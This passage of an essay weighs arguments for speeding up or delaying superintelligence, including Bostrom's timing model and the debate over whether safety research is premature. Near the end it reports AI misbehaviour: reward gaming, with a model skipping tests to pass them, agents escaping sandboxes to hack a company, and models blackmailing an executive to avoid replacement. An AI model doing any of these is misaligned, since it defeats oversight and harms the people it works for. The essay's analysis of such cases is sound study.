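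He then concluded that his 1997 design would have wiped out humanity for nothing. It would have turned everything it could reach into general-purpose tools, such as computers with no programs to run and stored energy with no use. This was presumably because a machine told to serve an unknown goal can only collect things that would help with almost any goal.

One commenter objected that not every mind is an optimization process of this sort, and that there was no evidence that self-modifying minds tend to become one. That is a good objection to using the idea as a theory of all AI, but the old argument needed every superintelligence to do what is right, so one workable design that didn't would refute it. The idea doesn't establish the value of *q*, only that we can't assume it is 1.

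The date of this change is uncertain. *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* puts it in late 2002, but Yudkowsky admits that he isn't sure what order the events happened in, "let alone what year". Another commenter thought that most of it happened about a year earlier, and remembered being relieved when the document on Friendly AI came out in late 2000 or early 2001. Timelines dates the first public version of that document to April 2001, slightly later than the commenter remembered. Late 2002 fits if Yudkowsky is right that the idea came after he put a draft paper on general intelligence online, which he did in April 2002.

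His reversal is a case study of one small group and doesn't prove that speed is wrong. People change their minds in both directions, and anyone who discounts his earlier confidence could discount his later confidence too. The missing case in his calculation is better evidence against speed, because anyone can check it without trusting him. Someone could still favor speed if they had good grounds for thinking that *q* is high or that waiting would make things worse.

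### Not ready to write code

Yudkowsky concluded that he should have refused to build an AI until he knew it was safe. The AI researcher Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, disagreed in the comments on *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*. He thought that anyone who tried to solve Friendliness without a concrete AI design would probably miss important things. He also expected solving Friendliness to take longer than building the first powerful AI, so a group that insisted on solving Friendliness first would be unlikely to win the race. Another commenter replied that getting there faster was pointless unless you knew your plan led somewhere good.

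Legg's objection is stronger than that reply allows. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a group that rushes has an 80% chance of being first and a 40% chance of success if it is, while its rivals would have a 30% chance of success if they were first. The overall chance of a good outcome is 38%. If the group takes its time, its chance of success if first rises to 60%, but its chance of being first drops to 20%, so the overall chance falls slightly, to 36%. But if the group would be no more likely to succeed by rushing than its rivals, it gains nothing by beating them and might as well be careful.

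The institute still intended to build an AI itself. In April 2003 Yudkowsky was looking for "extremely bright programmers", and from 2007 the institute's official purpose was to develop "safe, stable and self-modifying" general AI and to do research on safety. In 2013 it changed its purpose to ensuring that smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive impact, and it would build such an AI itself only "as necessary".

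Yudkowsky still doubted that anyone else could be slowed down. In *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, he told Horgan that he didn't see how any law he could reasonably decree would delay AI for very long on a planet full of computers. By 2024 the institute, now called MIRI, was hoping that governments would halt AI development for a long time, a policy Yudkowsky would have called suppression in 2000.

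## Present-day arguments for building superintelligence sooner

Yudkowsky no longer argues for building superintelligence sooner, but other people do, mostly for different reasons. Some say superintelligence is coming anyway. Others trust markets and evolution to produce something good, or think more capable machines should inherit the future. Still others point to the people who will die of ordinary causes during a delay.

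### Hastening what will happen anyway

The founders of Mechanize, a start-up that builds environments for training and testing AI models, think machines will inevitably take over all human jobs. In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) compare humanity to a stream flowing into a valley. Barriers can be put in its way, but the water eventually reaches the valley floor.

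Their evidence is that inventors often arrive at the same thing independently. Charles Martin Hall and Paul Héroult discovered the modern way to smelt aluminium in 1886, on opposite sides of the Atlantic. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876. Societies converge too. The Aztecs had developed separately from Spain for over 10,000 years, yet when Cortés reached them in 1519, they had irrigation, street grids, tax officials and a professional army.

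Nuclear power and human cloning are obvious counterexamples, since governments have held both back. Barnett and colleagues reply that nuclear power has good substitutes and that cloning would take decades to give anyone an advantage. They think nuclear weapons are a better comparison, because they have no substitute and many countries built them despite efforts to stop the spread. But only nine countries have nuclear weapons today, which is few for a technology from the 1940s.

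This is decent evidence that somebody will eventually build any technology with large and quick advantages, but much weaker evidence that every version would turn out the same. Barnett and colleagues mention that vertebrates and cephalopods independently evolved very similar eyes. But human eyes have a blind spot where the optic nerve passes through the retina, and octopus eyes don't.

Barnett and colleagues accept that people may be able to delay a technology, so even on their view the date of full automation is open. Aging is inevitable too, but that is no reason to speed it up. To conclude that full automation should happen sooner, they add a separate argument that it is desirable, because it would bring cures that extend billions of lives and perhaps an end to chronic pain. Their advice depends entirely on this argument. If they expected full automation to be a disaster, its inevitability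 would be a reason to delay it for as long as possible.

The telephone example also weakens the Mechanize founders' closing appeal for software engineers to help "accelerate the inevitable". If Gray was ready with the same invention, Bell sped up its arrival very little, and an engineer who joins Mechanize probably speeds up automation very little too. The founders could answer that even one day matters when so many people die daily, but then they would be arguing from the harm of delay.

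Drago, in *Technocalvinism*, sums up Mechanize's message as "you can't beat them, so you might as well join them". Drago, who co-founded Workshop Labs, rejects total determinism and thinks people can choose to develop some technologies ahead of others. Mechanize's business suggests that the details of how AI develops are still open. According to an announcement on the page for Hsu's podcast interview *Beff Jezos and Effective Accelerationism*, Mechanize counts the top AI labs among its customers and is offering $500,000 a year for an engineer to build tests for misaligned behaviour. Presumably the labs would buy such tests because they expect to change any model that fails.

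### Trusting markets and evolution

Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is a movement that wants technology, especially AI, to advance as fast as possible. Jezos and bayeslord (2022) set out its ideas in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*. Beff Jezos is the pseudonym of Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who now runs the company Extropic.

Effective accelerationists base their argument on thermodynamics. Drawing on the work of the physicist Jeremy England, they hold that matter tends to arrange itself in ways that capture more free energy and turn it into entropy, and that living things do this well, with intelligent ones doing it better. They also consider capitalism a form of intelligence, because competition moves resources to whoever can use them. They advise speeding this process up and following "the will of the universe".

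Their case against regulation resembles the event horizon thesis. They argue that civilization is chaotic and nobody can see all of it, so officials who try to steer it with models simple enough for humans to understand are bound to fail. They think it's better to let many people try many things and keep what works. They cite Fisher's theorem from population genetics, which they take to show that a population's average fitness rises faster when its members vary more.

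This is often good advice. When a restaurant fails, for example, other restaurants can learn from its mistakes. But nobody can learn from a failed experiment that kills everyone.

Fitness also differs from goodness. In biology, it means leaving more descendants, so bacteria become fitter when they evolve resistance to antibiotics. A commenter in *What are some good critiques of e/acc*, a thread on the Effective Altruism Forum, says the e/acc argument commits the naturalistic fallacy, since the universe doing something doesn't make it good. The commenter reports that accelerationists reply that fighting the universe is pointless because you'll lose, which repeats the argument from inevitability. A reader of the *Notes* imagines a doctor who declines to treat your mother's cancer because the nutrients in her body could feed younger living things.

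In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (2023) puts a similar trust in technology and markets, which he together calls the "techno-capital machine". He says he believes in accelerationism and points to vaccines, electric lighting and the Green Revolution in farming. He also cites the economist William Nordhaus, who found that the creators of a technology keep only about 2% of the value it produces, while everyone else gets the rest.

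This is evidence that new technology has usually been good for people, but it comes from technologies that people could repair or abandon when they went wrong. Andreessen believes we will always be the masters of technology, which people who worry about superintelligence doubt. He also says that if people stop an AI that would have prevented deaths, those deaths are "a form of murder". By the same reasoning, releasing an AI that kills people would be murder too, so we need to know whether AI is more likely to prevent deaths or cause them.

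Neither man seems to have changed his mind. In January 2026 Andreessen's firm, a16z, reposted a 2023 conversation about the manifesto. In April it posted a debate between Verdon and Vitalik Buterin, the founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum. a16z crypto's *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos* describes Verdon's position as pushing progress forward as quickly as possible. Buterin's alternative, "d/acc", also favours acceleration, but with more care to avoid concentrated power and loss of control. According to a16z's *Who Controls AI Acceleration* (2026), the two discussed whether anyone can or should steer AI progress.

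### Letting machines inherit the future

Some people would welcome superintelligence even if it replaced us. Richard Sutton, who shared the Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, argued in a 2023 talk called "AI Succession" that people should prepare for machines to succeed them instead of resisting. Jezos and bayeslord write that they have "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate" and compare attachment to the human form to the old belief that the Earth is the centre of the universe. They add that humans would never have evolved if all our ancestors had been afraid of new species branching off from their own.

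Machines may well become more capable than humans, but that alone doesn't give them a claim to the future, so the successionist argument also needs a premise about value. A successionist has to hold that something other than humanity matters, that machines will have more of it, and that it matters enough to outweigh the interests of the people they replace.

Few successionists would accept Bostrom's imaginary superintelligence that turns the universe into park benches as a worthy heir, however capable it was. They would probably say that a worthy successor also has to be conscious, curious or kind. That is a reasonable view, but to judge whether a successor will be worthy, they have to know something about what it will be like, and nobody can know that if it's completely unpredictable.

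Jezos and bayeslord try to deal with this by predicting that "zombie" intelligences, which aren't conscious, will lose out to conscious ones in evolution. They give no evidence, and the opposite could easily happen. If a machine could do the same work without being conscious, and consciousness used extra energy, competition would favour the unconscious machine.

Parents let their children inherit the world without knowing what they will do with it, so a successionist might ask why we should demand more from machines. But parents do know that nearly all children grow up to feel pain and pleasure, and to care about at least some other people.

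Even someone who accepts the value premise has little reason to hurry. If worthy successors would flourish for a billion years, a ten-year delay would lose one part in a hundred million of that time. Using those ten years to study what sort of successor we are building would be worthwhile if it raised the chance of a worthy one by more than a millionth of a percentage point.

### What a year's delay costs

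People alive now have a much better reason to want superintelligence soon. About 170,000 of them die every day, or 62 million a year. If superintelligence would end all deaths, a year's delay costs 62 million lives. Extinction would kill about 8.3 billion people, so the delay breaks even if it reduces the chance of extinction by

62 million / 8.3 billion ≈ 0.0075

or about 0.75 percentage points. If a year of safety work cuts the risk from 10% to 9%, waiting saves 83 million lives on average and is worth it. If it cuts the risk only to 9.5%, waiting saves about 42 million and isn't.

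This slightly overstates the loss from waiting, because superintelligence would save the 62 million people only if it went well. If it had a 50% chance of killing everyone, waiting a year would lose about 31 million lives, and the break-even point would be about 0.37 percentage points.

The table shows how the answer changes with the benefits assumed and the people counted, leaving that correction aside.

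| Assumption | Loss from a year's delay | Loss from extinction | Break-even cut in extinction risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence ends all deaths | 62 million lives | 8.3 billion lives | 0.75 points |
| It prevents half of all deaths | 31 million lives | 8.3 billion lives | 0.37 points |
| It gives each person 20 more years | 1.2 billion life-years | 498 billion life-years | 0.25 points |
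| It ends all deaths, and we also count 100 billion future people | 62 million lives | 108.3 billion lives | 0.06 points |

In the third row, people would have 40 years left on average without superintelligence and 60 with it. Each of them would lose 60 years in an extinction, while someone who dies during the delay would miss only the extra 20.

Waiting also exposes humanity to other dangers, such as engineered pandemics. If these carry a 0.1% chance of extinction each year, and superintelligence would remove that risk, we should add about 0.1 points to every figure in the last column. Binder (2021) weighs such dangers against the danger from AI in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, and was surprised by how easily an AI risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. Selfish actors who value their own survival should accept even more risk, so spreading safety techniques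 might not always make the world safer.

### Bostrom's timing model

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) examines the same trade-off in much more detail. He compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. He considers only the interests of people who already exist and leaves future generations for later work.

He first compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. Without it, he assumes, people have 40 years left on average. With it, everyone's yearly risk of death falls to that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07%, which gives a life expectancy of around 1,400 years. If launching has a probability *x* of killing everyone, it increases life expectancy when

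(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any *x* below about 97%. If superintelligence extended life expectancy only to 60 years, the limit would be 33%.

The 97% figure applies only if the alternative is never to launch, so it is easy to misread as an acceptable level of risk. It also depends on preferring a 3% chance of living 1,400 years to a certain 40. Bostrom notes that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying immediately.

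He then lets people choose when to launch. Let *p*₀ be the chance that a launch today would kill everyone, and suppose that safety work shrinks this chance at a constant rate *r*. Let *m*₀ be the yearly death rate before superintelligence and *m*₁ the rate after it. If the launch happens after *t* years, a person's expected remaining life is

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t)) / m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt)) / m₁

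The first part is the time people can expect to live before the launch. The second is the chance of surviving until then, multiplied by the chance that the launch succeeds and by the 1,400 years that follow. The best waiting time is

t* = (1/r) × ln( p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁) )

or zero if this is negative. Some of his results are below.

| Yearly reduction in the risk | Risk today 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
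|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8.2 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The reductions are relative, so a 10% reduction takes a 50% risk down to 45% after a year. The longest waits come when the initial risk is high and safety work moves at a moderate pace, because waiting achieves little if the work is very slow and people don't need to wait long if it's very fast.

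Bostrom thinks his basic result, that very long waits are rarely best, holds under different assumptions, but the best waiting time can change a lot. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 1% a year, it's best to launch now in the simplest version of his model. If people value each future year 3% less than the one before, the best wait is 29 years. If life after superintelligence is also twice as good, it's best to launch now. And if extra years matter less to people who already expect many, the best wait is 4.4 years.

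One of the assumptions also makes short delays look more harmful than they are. Bostrom gets a life expectancy of 40 years by assuming one person in 40 dies every year. That would be about 208 million people, more than three times the real number, which is lower because much of the world's population is young and most deaths will come decades from now. If you put the real death rate of 0.75% into his formula, the best wait for a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year goes from eight months to about eleven years. Eleven is too high, because the death rate among people alive today will rise as they age, but the best wait would still be several years. The 97% figure isn't affected, since it depends only on life expectancy.

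In a later version of the model, safety work goes much faster once researchers have the finished system to study. Suppose that system is five years away and the risk today is 50%. In one of Bostrom's scenarios, once the system is finished, safety work cuts the risk by 70% a year for the first few months, by 25% a year for the next year, and more slowly after that. The best plan in that scenario is to pause for 1.3 years before launching. If developers could skip the first five years, they should, and still pause for 1.3 years. Bostrom sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". His advice to hurry at first depends on researchers learning much more from the finished system than from its predecessors.

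Häggström's *Full speed ahead* (2026) calls Bostrom's paper an argument for accelerationism, a position Häggström finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Bostrom says his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy, but he lists many ways a pause could backfire, such as by moving the work to less scrupulous developers or becoming permanent. He also recognises that a call for a pause could help even if it failed, by increasing funding for safety work.

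### Whose interests count

Even purely selfish people would disagree about when to launch superintelligence. A healthy 20-year-old has less than a 0.1% chance of dying in the next year, so a year's delay is in her interest if it cuts the risk from AI by 0.1 percentage points. For someone with a 10% chance of dying in that year, the delay would have to cut the risk by up to ten percentage points. Bostrom concludes that people who are old, sick or poor should generally want an earlier launch, and that giving extra weight to the worst off strengthens the case for launching sooner.

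Most people aren't purely selfish, though. In a comment on the LessWrong version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one reader objected that people also want their children to be happy and the world not to end. Bostrom replied that concern for children favours a later launch, but concern for elderly parents favours an earlier one. That is a fair reply about children who already exist, but it doesn't address the wish for the world to continue, which he left for a separate analysis.

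Another reader pointed out that any earlier generation could have used this reasoning to gamble everything on a tiny chance of immortality, in which case humanity would probably have died out long ago. Bostrom wanted to see what follows if only existing people matter. He doesn't claim that this is true, but he thinks it may be one part of a more plausible view. In his 2003 work, which counted future generations, he showed that even very long delays could be best if they lowered extinction risk. Whether future people count can matter more than any number in the model. In the table of break-even points, counting 100 billion future people made the required cut in risk about thirteen times smaller.

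### Promises from beyond the horizon

The argument that delaying superintelligence means losing its benefits depends on predictions about life afterwards, such as cures for ageing and lives of 1,400 years. Anyone who makes this argument has to reject, as Bostrom did in 1998, the strong event horizon claim that nobody can know anything about the world after the singularity. It would be inconsistent to use that claim against safety research while promising cancer patients that superintelligence will save them.

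The surgery analogy has a similar weakness. A heart surgeon can tell a patient how many people survived the same operation, but nobody has launched a superintelligence before. Bostrom tries initial risks from 1% to 99%, and there are no past cases to show which is right.

The physicist Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, argues in his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human* that we can still choose not to build superintelligence, and that powerful AI tools under human control could provide most of the benefits people want from it. If he's right, waiting would lead to fewer than 62 million deaths a year, because the tools would prevent some of them. If they prevented half, the break-even point would fall to about 0.37 points.

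Bostrom's model supports this part of the reply. He suggests it might make sense to wait 50 years before launching superintelligence if we became confident that medicine would slow age-related decline by 90% within five years. Barnett and colleagues think tools will lose to machines that work on their own, because a person with a vacuum cleaner can clean only one room at a time, while a thousand robots can clean a thousand. That may be true of cleaning, but a drug that scientists discover with an AI tool can still reach everyone who needs it.

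## The objection that safety research comes too early

In one version of Bostrom's timing model, safety work goes much faster once researchers have the finished system to study. Some people go further than Bostrom and conclude that safety research before then is mostly wasted. They argue that engineers make a machine safe by learning how it fails, which they can't do until somebody knows how it works. On this view, if superintelligence will run on principles nobody has discovered yet, today's researchers are fixing faults in a different kind of machine.

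People who raise this objection can accept that the danger is real. In terms of the difference-making condition, they can hold that *q* − *p* is close to zero for work done today and much larger for the same work done later, so the money should be saved until then.

### Mars and the turbojet

The best-known version of this objection comes from Andrew Ng, who helped start Google's deep learning team and then moved to the Chinese search company Baidu. In a February 2015 interview, online as Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, he said he didn't work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. He said that Mars might be crowded in a few hundred years, and people there might be dying of pollution, but nobody could do anything productive about it in 2015. Higginbotham (2016) reports in *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*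 that Ng used the comparison again at a conference in March 2016.

Ng cited translation programs, which had been trained on more English and Chinese text than anyone could read in a lifetime but still translated far worse than people who had seen a fraction of it. He concluded that human-level AI would need significantly different algorithms. Today's language models translate well enough that his example no longer holds, though they still need far more text than a person does.

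He was also answering a worry that few researchers had. Eden (2016) reviewed the debate in *The Singularity Controversy* and found that nearly all serious accounts rejected the malevolent robot seen in films. They described the danger as a machine that pursued some other goal and was indifferent to people.

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning, has made the objection for almost as long. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Reply to LeCun on AI safety*, quotes a Facebook post in which LeCun put any risk at least a few decades away. According to TechSpot, he told the BBC in 2023 that asking how to make human-level AI safe was like asking someone in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe. In a fuller statement, quoted in *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety*, he makes the same comparison but uses 1920. He adds that AI will become safe as cars and aeroplanes did, by "iterative refinement",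 and that mistakes along the way may hurt some people but won't wipe out humanity. He thinks it's far too early to call the problem unsolvable when no one has a "semi credible design" yet.

LeCun makes a good point about jets in TIME's *Yann LeCun*. He says that airliners took decades of fine-tuning to become very safe, and that it is much easier to imagine hundreds of ways an engine could blow up than to design one that doesn't.

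But some work done in 1920 did turn out to be useful for jet safety. That year A. A. Griffith, an engineer at the Royal Aircraft Establishment, presented his theory of why materials with tiny cracks break under loads far below their expected strength. In 1954 two Comets, the first jet airliners, broke up in the air, and investigators blamed metal fatigue, which makes small cracks grow. Engineers now use descendants of Griffith's theory to decide how often to inspect an aircraft for cracks. Griffith wasn't trying to make jets safer, though, and nobody at the time could have identified his paper as the one that would matter.

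### What Ng and LeCun say now

Neither man has changed his mind, but Ng now argues differently. In December 2023, he told a US Senate forum that the chance of AI causing human extinction was about one in 10 million over a century. *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Ng called warnings of extinction "much more science fiction than science" and accused the industry of amplifying them to gain publicity and shape regulation.

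This objection differs from the one about Mars. Someone who thinks the work is premature should still expect to do it one day. But if the whole risk is one in 10 million, then at the $10 trillion stakes used earlier, removing it completely would be worth $1 million. The officials' $200 million testing programme would be a waste of money in any year, however much anyone knew about the design.

LeCun still makes something like his old argument. In October 2026 he said he had "zero concerns" about a run of incidents that included OpenAI's agents hacking the AI company Hugging Face in July. Forlini (2026) reports in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* that LeCun blamed the sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain the agents, which he called leaky and horribly designed. He said the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do". He meant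 this to be reassuring, but a machine that does exactly what people ask, by means none of them wanted, is fairly close to the indifferent machine that Eden described.

Later that month, LeCun said in Seoul that AI with proper safety standards is safer than building jets, and argued that because AI improves gradually across many fields, no superhuman system will suddenly appear and take over (박 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*). In LeCun and Manyika (2026), *Learning Abstractions*, he says he has no doubt that machines will one day match humans in every domain, but that this will first take "a few conceptual breakthroughs", so on his view the design of such machines is still unknown.

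Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* describes LeCun arguing for "objective-driven" systems that are safe by design. Such a system would choose its actions by minimising an objective function that its makers specify. Anyone can already ask what the system would do if its makers specified that function badly, so it isn't too early to ask at least one safety question about LeCun's design.

Other senior researchers object to the topic more than to its timing. Michael I. Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning, calls superintelligence a science-fiction term in Cerf (2026), *Michael I. Jordan on AI*. He doesn't mind people discussing it behind the scenes, but thinks the discussion does real harm when it dominates public debate.

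### Collingridge's dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described a problem with controlling new technology that is now called Collingridge's dilemma. Early on, people can change a technology easily, but they don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, industries and habits have grown up around it, and changing it is slow and expensive. In the 1900s, for instance, a British royal commission on the motor car worried a good deal about dust from untarred roads. Nobody then could have foreseen what cars would do to cities, and by the time it was obvious, the cities had already spread out along the roads.

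The objection that safety research is premature relies on the first half of the dilemma, that we know too little early on to plan well. Waiting cures that ignorance, but it leads to the second half, that problems are harder to fix later. Most technologies can still be corrected late, at greater expense, but late action might not work at all on a superintelligence that has its own goals and can resist correction.

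Collingridge assumed that decision makers would get things wrong, so instead of better forecasting he recommended choosing options they could reverse quickly and cheaply once they found out. People can follow this advice without predicting the future or knowing a machine's design. A hospital that adopts an AI system, for example, can keep enough trained staff to run without it.

LeCun would probably say that AI developers don't face the dilemma, because they will notice problems as they arise and fix them before going further. A commenter on *Transcript and brief response to Twitter conversation*, which covers an exchange between LeCun and Yudkowsky, replied that "we will see the threat and stop" is a very different claim from "there is no threat". The commenter thought the main disagreement was about how much warning people would get and how reliably companies like Meta, where LeCun then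 worked, would stop.

The Hugging Face incident supports LeCun to some extent, because it was a warning that came before any catastrophe and engineers can learn from it. But a warning helps only if somebody knows what to do next. If the remedy takes ten years of research and the warning comes two years before the problem, the remedy won't be ready in time.

### The asteroid and the existing methods

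Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist, argues in *Human Compatible* (2019) that when to start working on a problem depends on how long the solution will take as well as on when the problem will arrive. If astronomers found a large asteroid that would hit the Earth in fifty years, nobody would suggest waiting until it was five years away. He also thinks Andrew Ng's comparison of worrying about AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars leaves out what people are trying to do. Nobody is moving billions of people to Mars, but companies are spending enormous sums on building human-level AI. Russell compares this to planning to move humanity to Mars without considering what people will breathe there.

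The asteroid analogy deals well with the claim that the problem is too far away, but less well with Ng's other claim, that he wouldn't know how to work on it. Astronomers can calculate an asteroid's path, and they know that pushing it early will help. A closer match to AI would be an asteroid whose size, material and direction are all unknown, and it's hard to say what engineers should build to stop it.

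Christiano answered that part of the objection in a 2016 essay, *Prosaic AI Alignment*. He thought developers might reach human-level AI by scaling up methods they already had, such as neural networks and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. He argued that safety research on those methods made sense even if nobody was confident this would happen. If it did, researchers who had studied the methods would be ready. Human-level AI would also probably arrive sooner this way than if it required new ideas. Fewer people would be working on safety by then, so each person's work would matter more. Researchers could also run experiments on existing systems.

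His argument replaces an impossible question about an unknown machine with a bet that large language models will lead to superintelligence. LeCun thinks this is a bad bet because he expects these models to be a dead end. If he is right, some of the safety work on them will be useless, but it is still possible to do.

### Ord's analysis of timing

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (July 2014), the philosopher Toby Ord listed the main reasons to do some kinds of work now and to leave others for later.

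One argument against starting early is what Ord calls nearsightedness. The further away a danger is, the harder it is to tell what form it will take. Someone who spends ten years making self-improving AI safer may find that AI wasn't the biggest risk, that other researchers would have done the work anyway, or that regulation mattered more. Later tools might also have made the same work easier. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later.

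Other kinds of work are worth more the earlier they happen. If a field is heading in the wrong direction, changing course sooner saves more wasted effort. Skills and better-run organisations are useful for longer if they are developed early. Early growth can help most of all, and Ord thought an hour spent recruiting people early on could well produce a hundred extra hours of work later. Nearsightedness is also less of a problem when building up money and political influence, because people can use them against whatever the danger turns out to be.

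He was least sure about what he called serial depth. Builders can't start the tenth floor of a skyscraper before finishing the ninth, however many builders there are. If a solution needs five discoveries, each of which depends on the one before and takes two years, somebody has to start at least ten years before the solution is needed. His examples from business suggested lead times of only a couple of years.

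Ord left out one more reason to start early, which is that fewer people are doing the work. Suppose each extra researcher adds less than the one before, so that with *n* people in the field, one more adds 1/*n* units of progress. (This means that every doubling of the field adds about the same amount.) If the work has a probability *r* of being relevant to the systems people eventually build, then the expected contribution of one more researcher is

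value = r / n

Suppose 100 people do early work that has a 0.3 chance of being relevant, and 1,000 people do late work that has a 0.9 chance.

| Chance that early work is relevant | Value of one more early researcher | Value of one more late researcher | Better time to work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.0050 | 0.0009 | Early |
| 0.3 | 0.0030 | 0.0009 | Early |
| 0.09 | 0.0009 | 0.0009 | No difference |
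| 0.05 | 0.0005 | 0.0009 | Late |

The early researcher contributes more than three times as much as the later one, despite being seven times as likely to work on the wrong thing. Waiting is better only if the early work's chance of being relevant is below 0.09, a tenth of the later work's chance. So even with Ord's pessimistic figure, a field a tenth of the size would roughly make up for the early researcher's nearsightedness.

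The result depends heavily on how fast the returns fall. If one more researcher adds 1/√*n* instead of 1/*n*, the early and late researchers contribute almost the same amount, 0.030 and 0.028. If returns don't fall at all, the late researcher contributes three times as much. Waiting also does better if the later field stays small. In the original example, the two researchers contribute equally if the later field has 300 people.

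But superintelligence may arrive before the late researchers start. If the chance of that is 50%, one more of them is worth only 0.00045, and early work is better at any relevance above 0.045. Ord's later essay *Broad Timelines* argues that nobody knows when AI will transform the world and nobody should feel sure. Ord thinks people can plan without waiting for certainty, and that the uncertainty matters even more for the whole portfolio of work than for one person's choices.

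Recruiting does best in this example. If a year of early recruiting brings in 100 extra researcher-years later, they are worth about 0.086 in total, even allowing for the extra crowding. That is nearly thirty times as much as a year of early research. But this assumes that the recruits do the work their recruiter had in mind. Ord himself warned that rapid growth could change a movement's values. Effective altruism, for example, has put a lot of effort into getting people to work on AI risk. Forlini notes that many of Anthropic's founding staff are known to be sympathetic to the movement, and Anthropic now builds some of the most capable AI systems in the world. It is hard to tell whether that is a success or a failure for the recruiters, which makes it a good example of complex cluelessness.

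In 2014 the median expert in a survey Ord cited gave a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040. Ord therefore recommended spending a decade setting the field's direction and building it up, with more specific research in later decades. That first decade ended in 2024, so even on Ord's cautious schedule, it is now time for the more specific research.

### Which early ideas carried over

By 2026 we can check some of the early work against the systems people have since built. The idea that has lasted best is that a learning system will game its reward by finding a way to score well without doing what its designers wanted. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999), by Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell, is a good early account. It describes a program that was learning to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. Its designers rewarded it for getting closer but forgot to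 penalise it for moving away, so it rode in small circles near the start and collected the reward on every lap.

The three authors also found a fix. Give each position a score Φ, and make the bonus for moving from one position to another depend on the difference between their scores:

bonus = γΦ(new position) − Φ(old position)

Here γ is the discount factor the system applies to later rewards. If γ is 1, the bonuses around any closed loop add up to zero, so the system gains nothing by riding in circles.

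*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), by Baker and colleagues at OpenAI, describes a language model that did much the same thing with code. During training, it learned to make tests pass by skipping them instead of writing the program they were supposed to check. The 1999 diagnosis fits this case, but the remedy doesn't help much, because it keeps a bonus from distorting a correct reward, and here the reward itself was wrong. Still, Ng had done useful early work on a central problem of AI safety sixteen years before he compared such work to worrying about Mars.

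Learning from human feedback also carried over. In the 2000s, researchers already trained simple programs by having people press buttons to approve or disapprove. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano and colleagues had people compare pairs of short video clips, and used about 900 comparisons to train a simulated robot to do a backflip. Developers later used the same approach to make language models helpful. As LeCun describes it in his conversation with Manyika, the model produces many outputs, people rate them, and the system adjusts to favour the good ones. He thinks the approach has a serious limit, because people can't rate answers to every question, and a model that seemed brilliant can suddenly produce nonsense when a question falls outside its training.

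Safety researchers disagree about whether this success did any good. Christiano argued in a 2023 retrospective, *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, that the method was a necessary first step towards harder alignment problems and hadn't sped up AI very much. His critics reply that it helped make ChatGPT a commercial hit, which brought in the investment that is now shortening the time left. Some of the early work on feedback had nothing to do with safety, so the method might well have been developed anyway. Ord gave this kind of possibility as one of his reasons for waiting.

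Vinge's doubts about confining a machine look more justified after the events of July 2026, although the agents at OpenAI escaped through bad sandboxes, not by persuading anyone to free them. Eden's review also mentions the theorist Stephen Omohundro's 2008 argument that self-preservation might be a basic drive in AI systems, because a machine that has been switched off can't achieve its goal. In 2025, Anthropic tested models from several companies in a fictional office scenario, and some blackmailed an executive to avoid being replaced. The scenario was contrived, but the behaviour was roughly what Omohundro's argument suggested.

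Much of the formal work on idealized agents has been far less useful so far. Before 2016, MIRI concentrated on the mathematics of perfectly rational agents, including proofs about agents that rewrite themselves. These agents have explicit goals and reason about their own code. A language model has billions of numbers that nobody can read as a list of goals, so the theorems are of little help in understanding it. In 2020, MIRI reported that the research programme it had started in 2017 to get around such difficulties had largely failed. Defenders of the formal work say it was meant to make people less confused about what a safe agent would be, not to be applied to a particular system. That may be true, but it is very hard to check.

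People also disagree about what the early writers predicted. Matthew Barnett, who later co-founded Mechanize, argued in *Evaluating the Historical Value Misspecification Argument* (2023) that MIRI's researchers had treated getting a machine to understand human values as a large part of the problem, and that GPT-4 already understood them fairly well. Yudkowsky and others replied that they had always expected a superintelligence to understand what people want, and that the hard part was making it care. Old passages support each side. Engineers couldn't get much guidance from predictions that informed readers interpret so differently.

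So the early descriptions of how a goal-driven system might go wrong have mostly held up, while few of the early designs for a safe one have. Griffith's contribution to jets was similarly a theory of how things break. This record suggests that work on reward gaming has a chance of relevance well above 0.09, and that the formal work's chance is perhaps below it. But I had to pick these examples with hindsight, and anyone who does that will tend to remember the work that proved relevant.

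### Thorstad's doubts about growth

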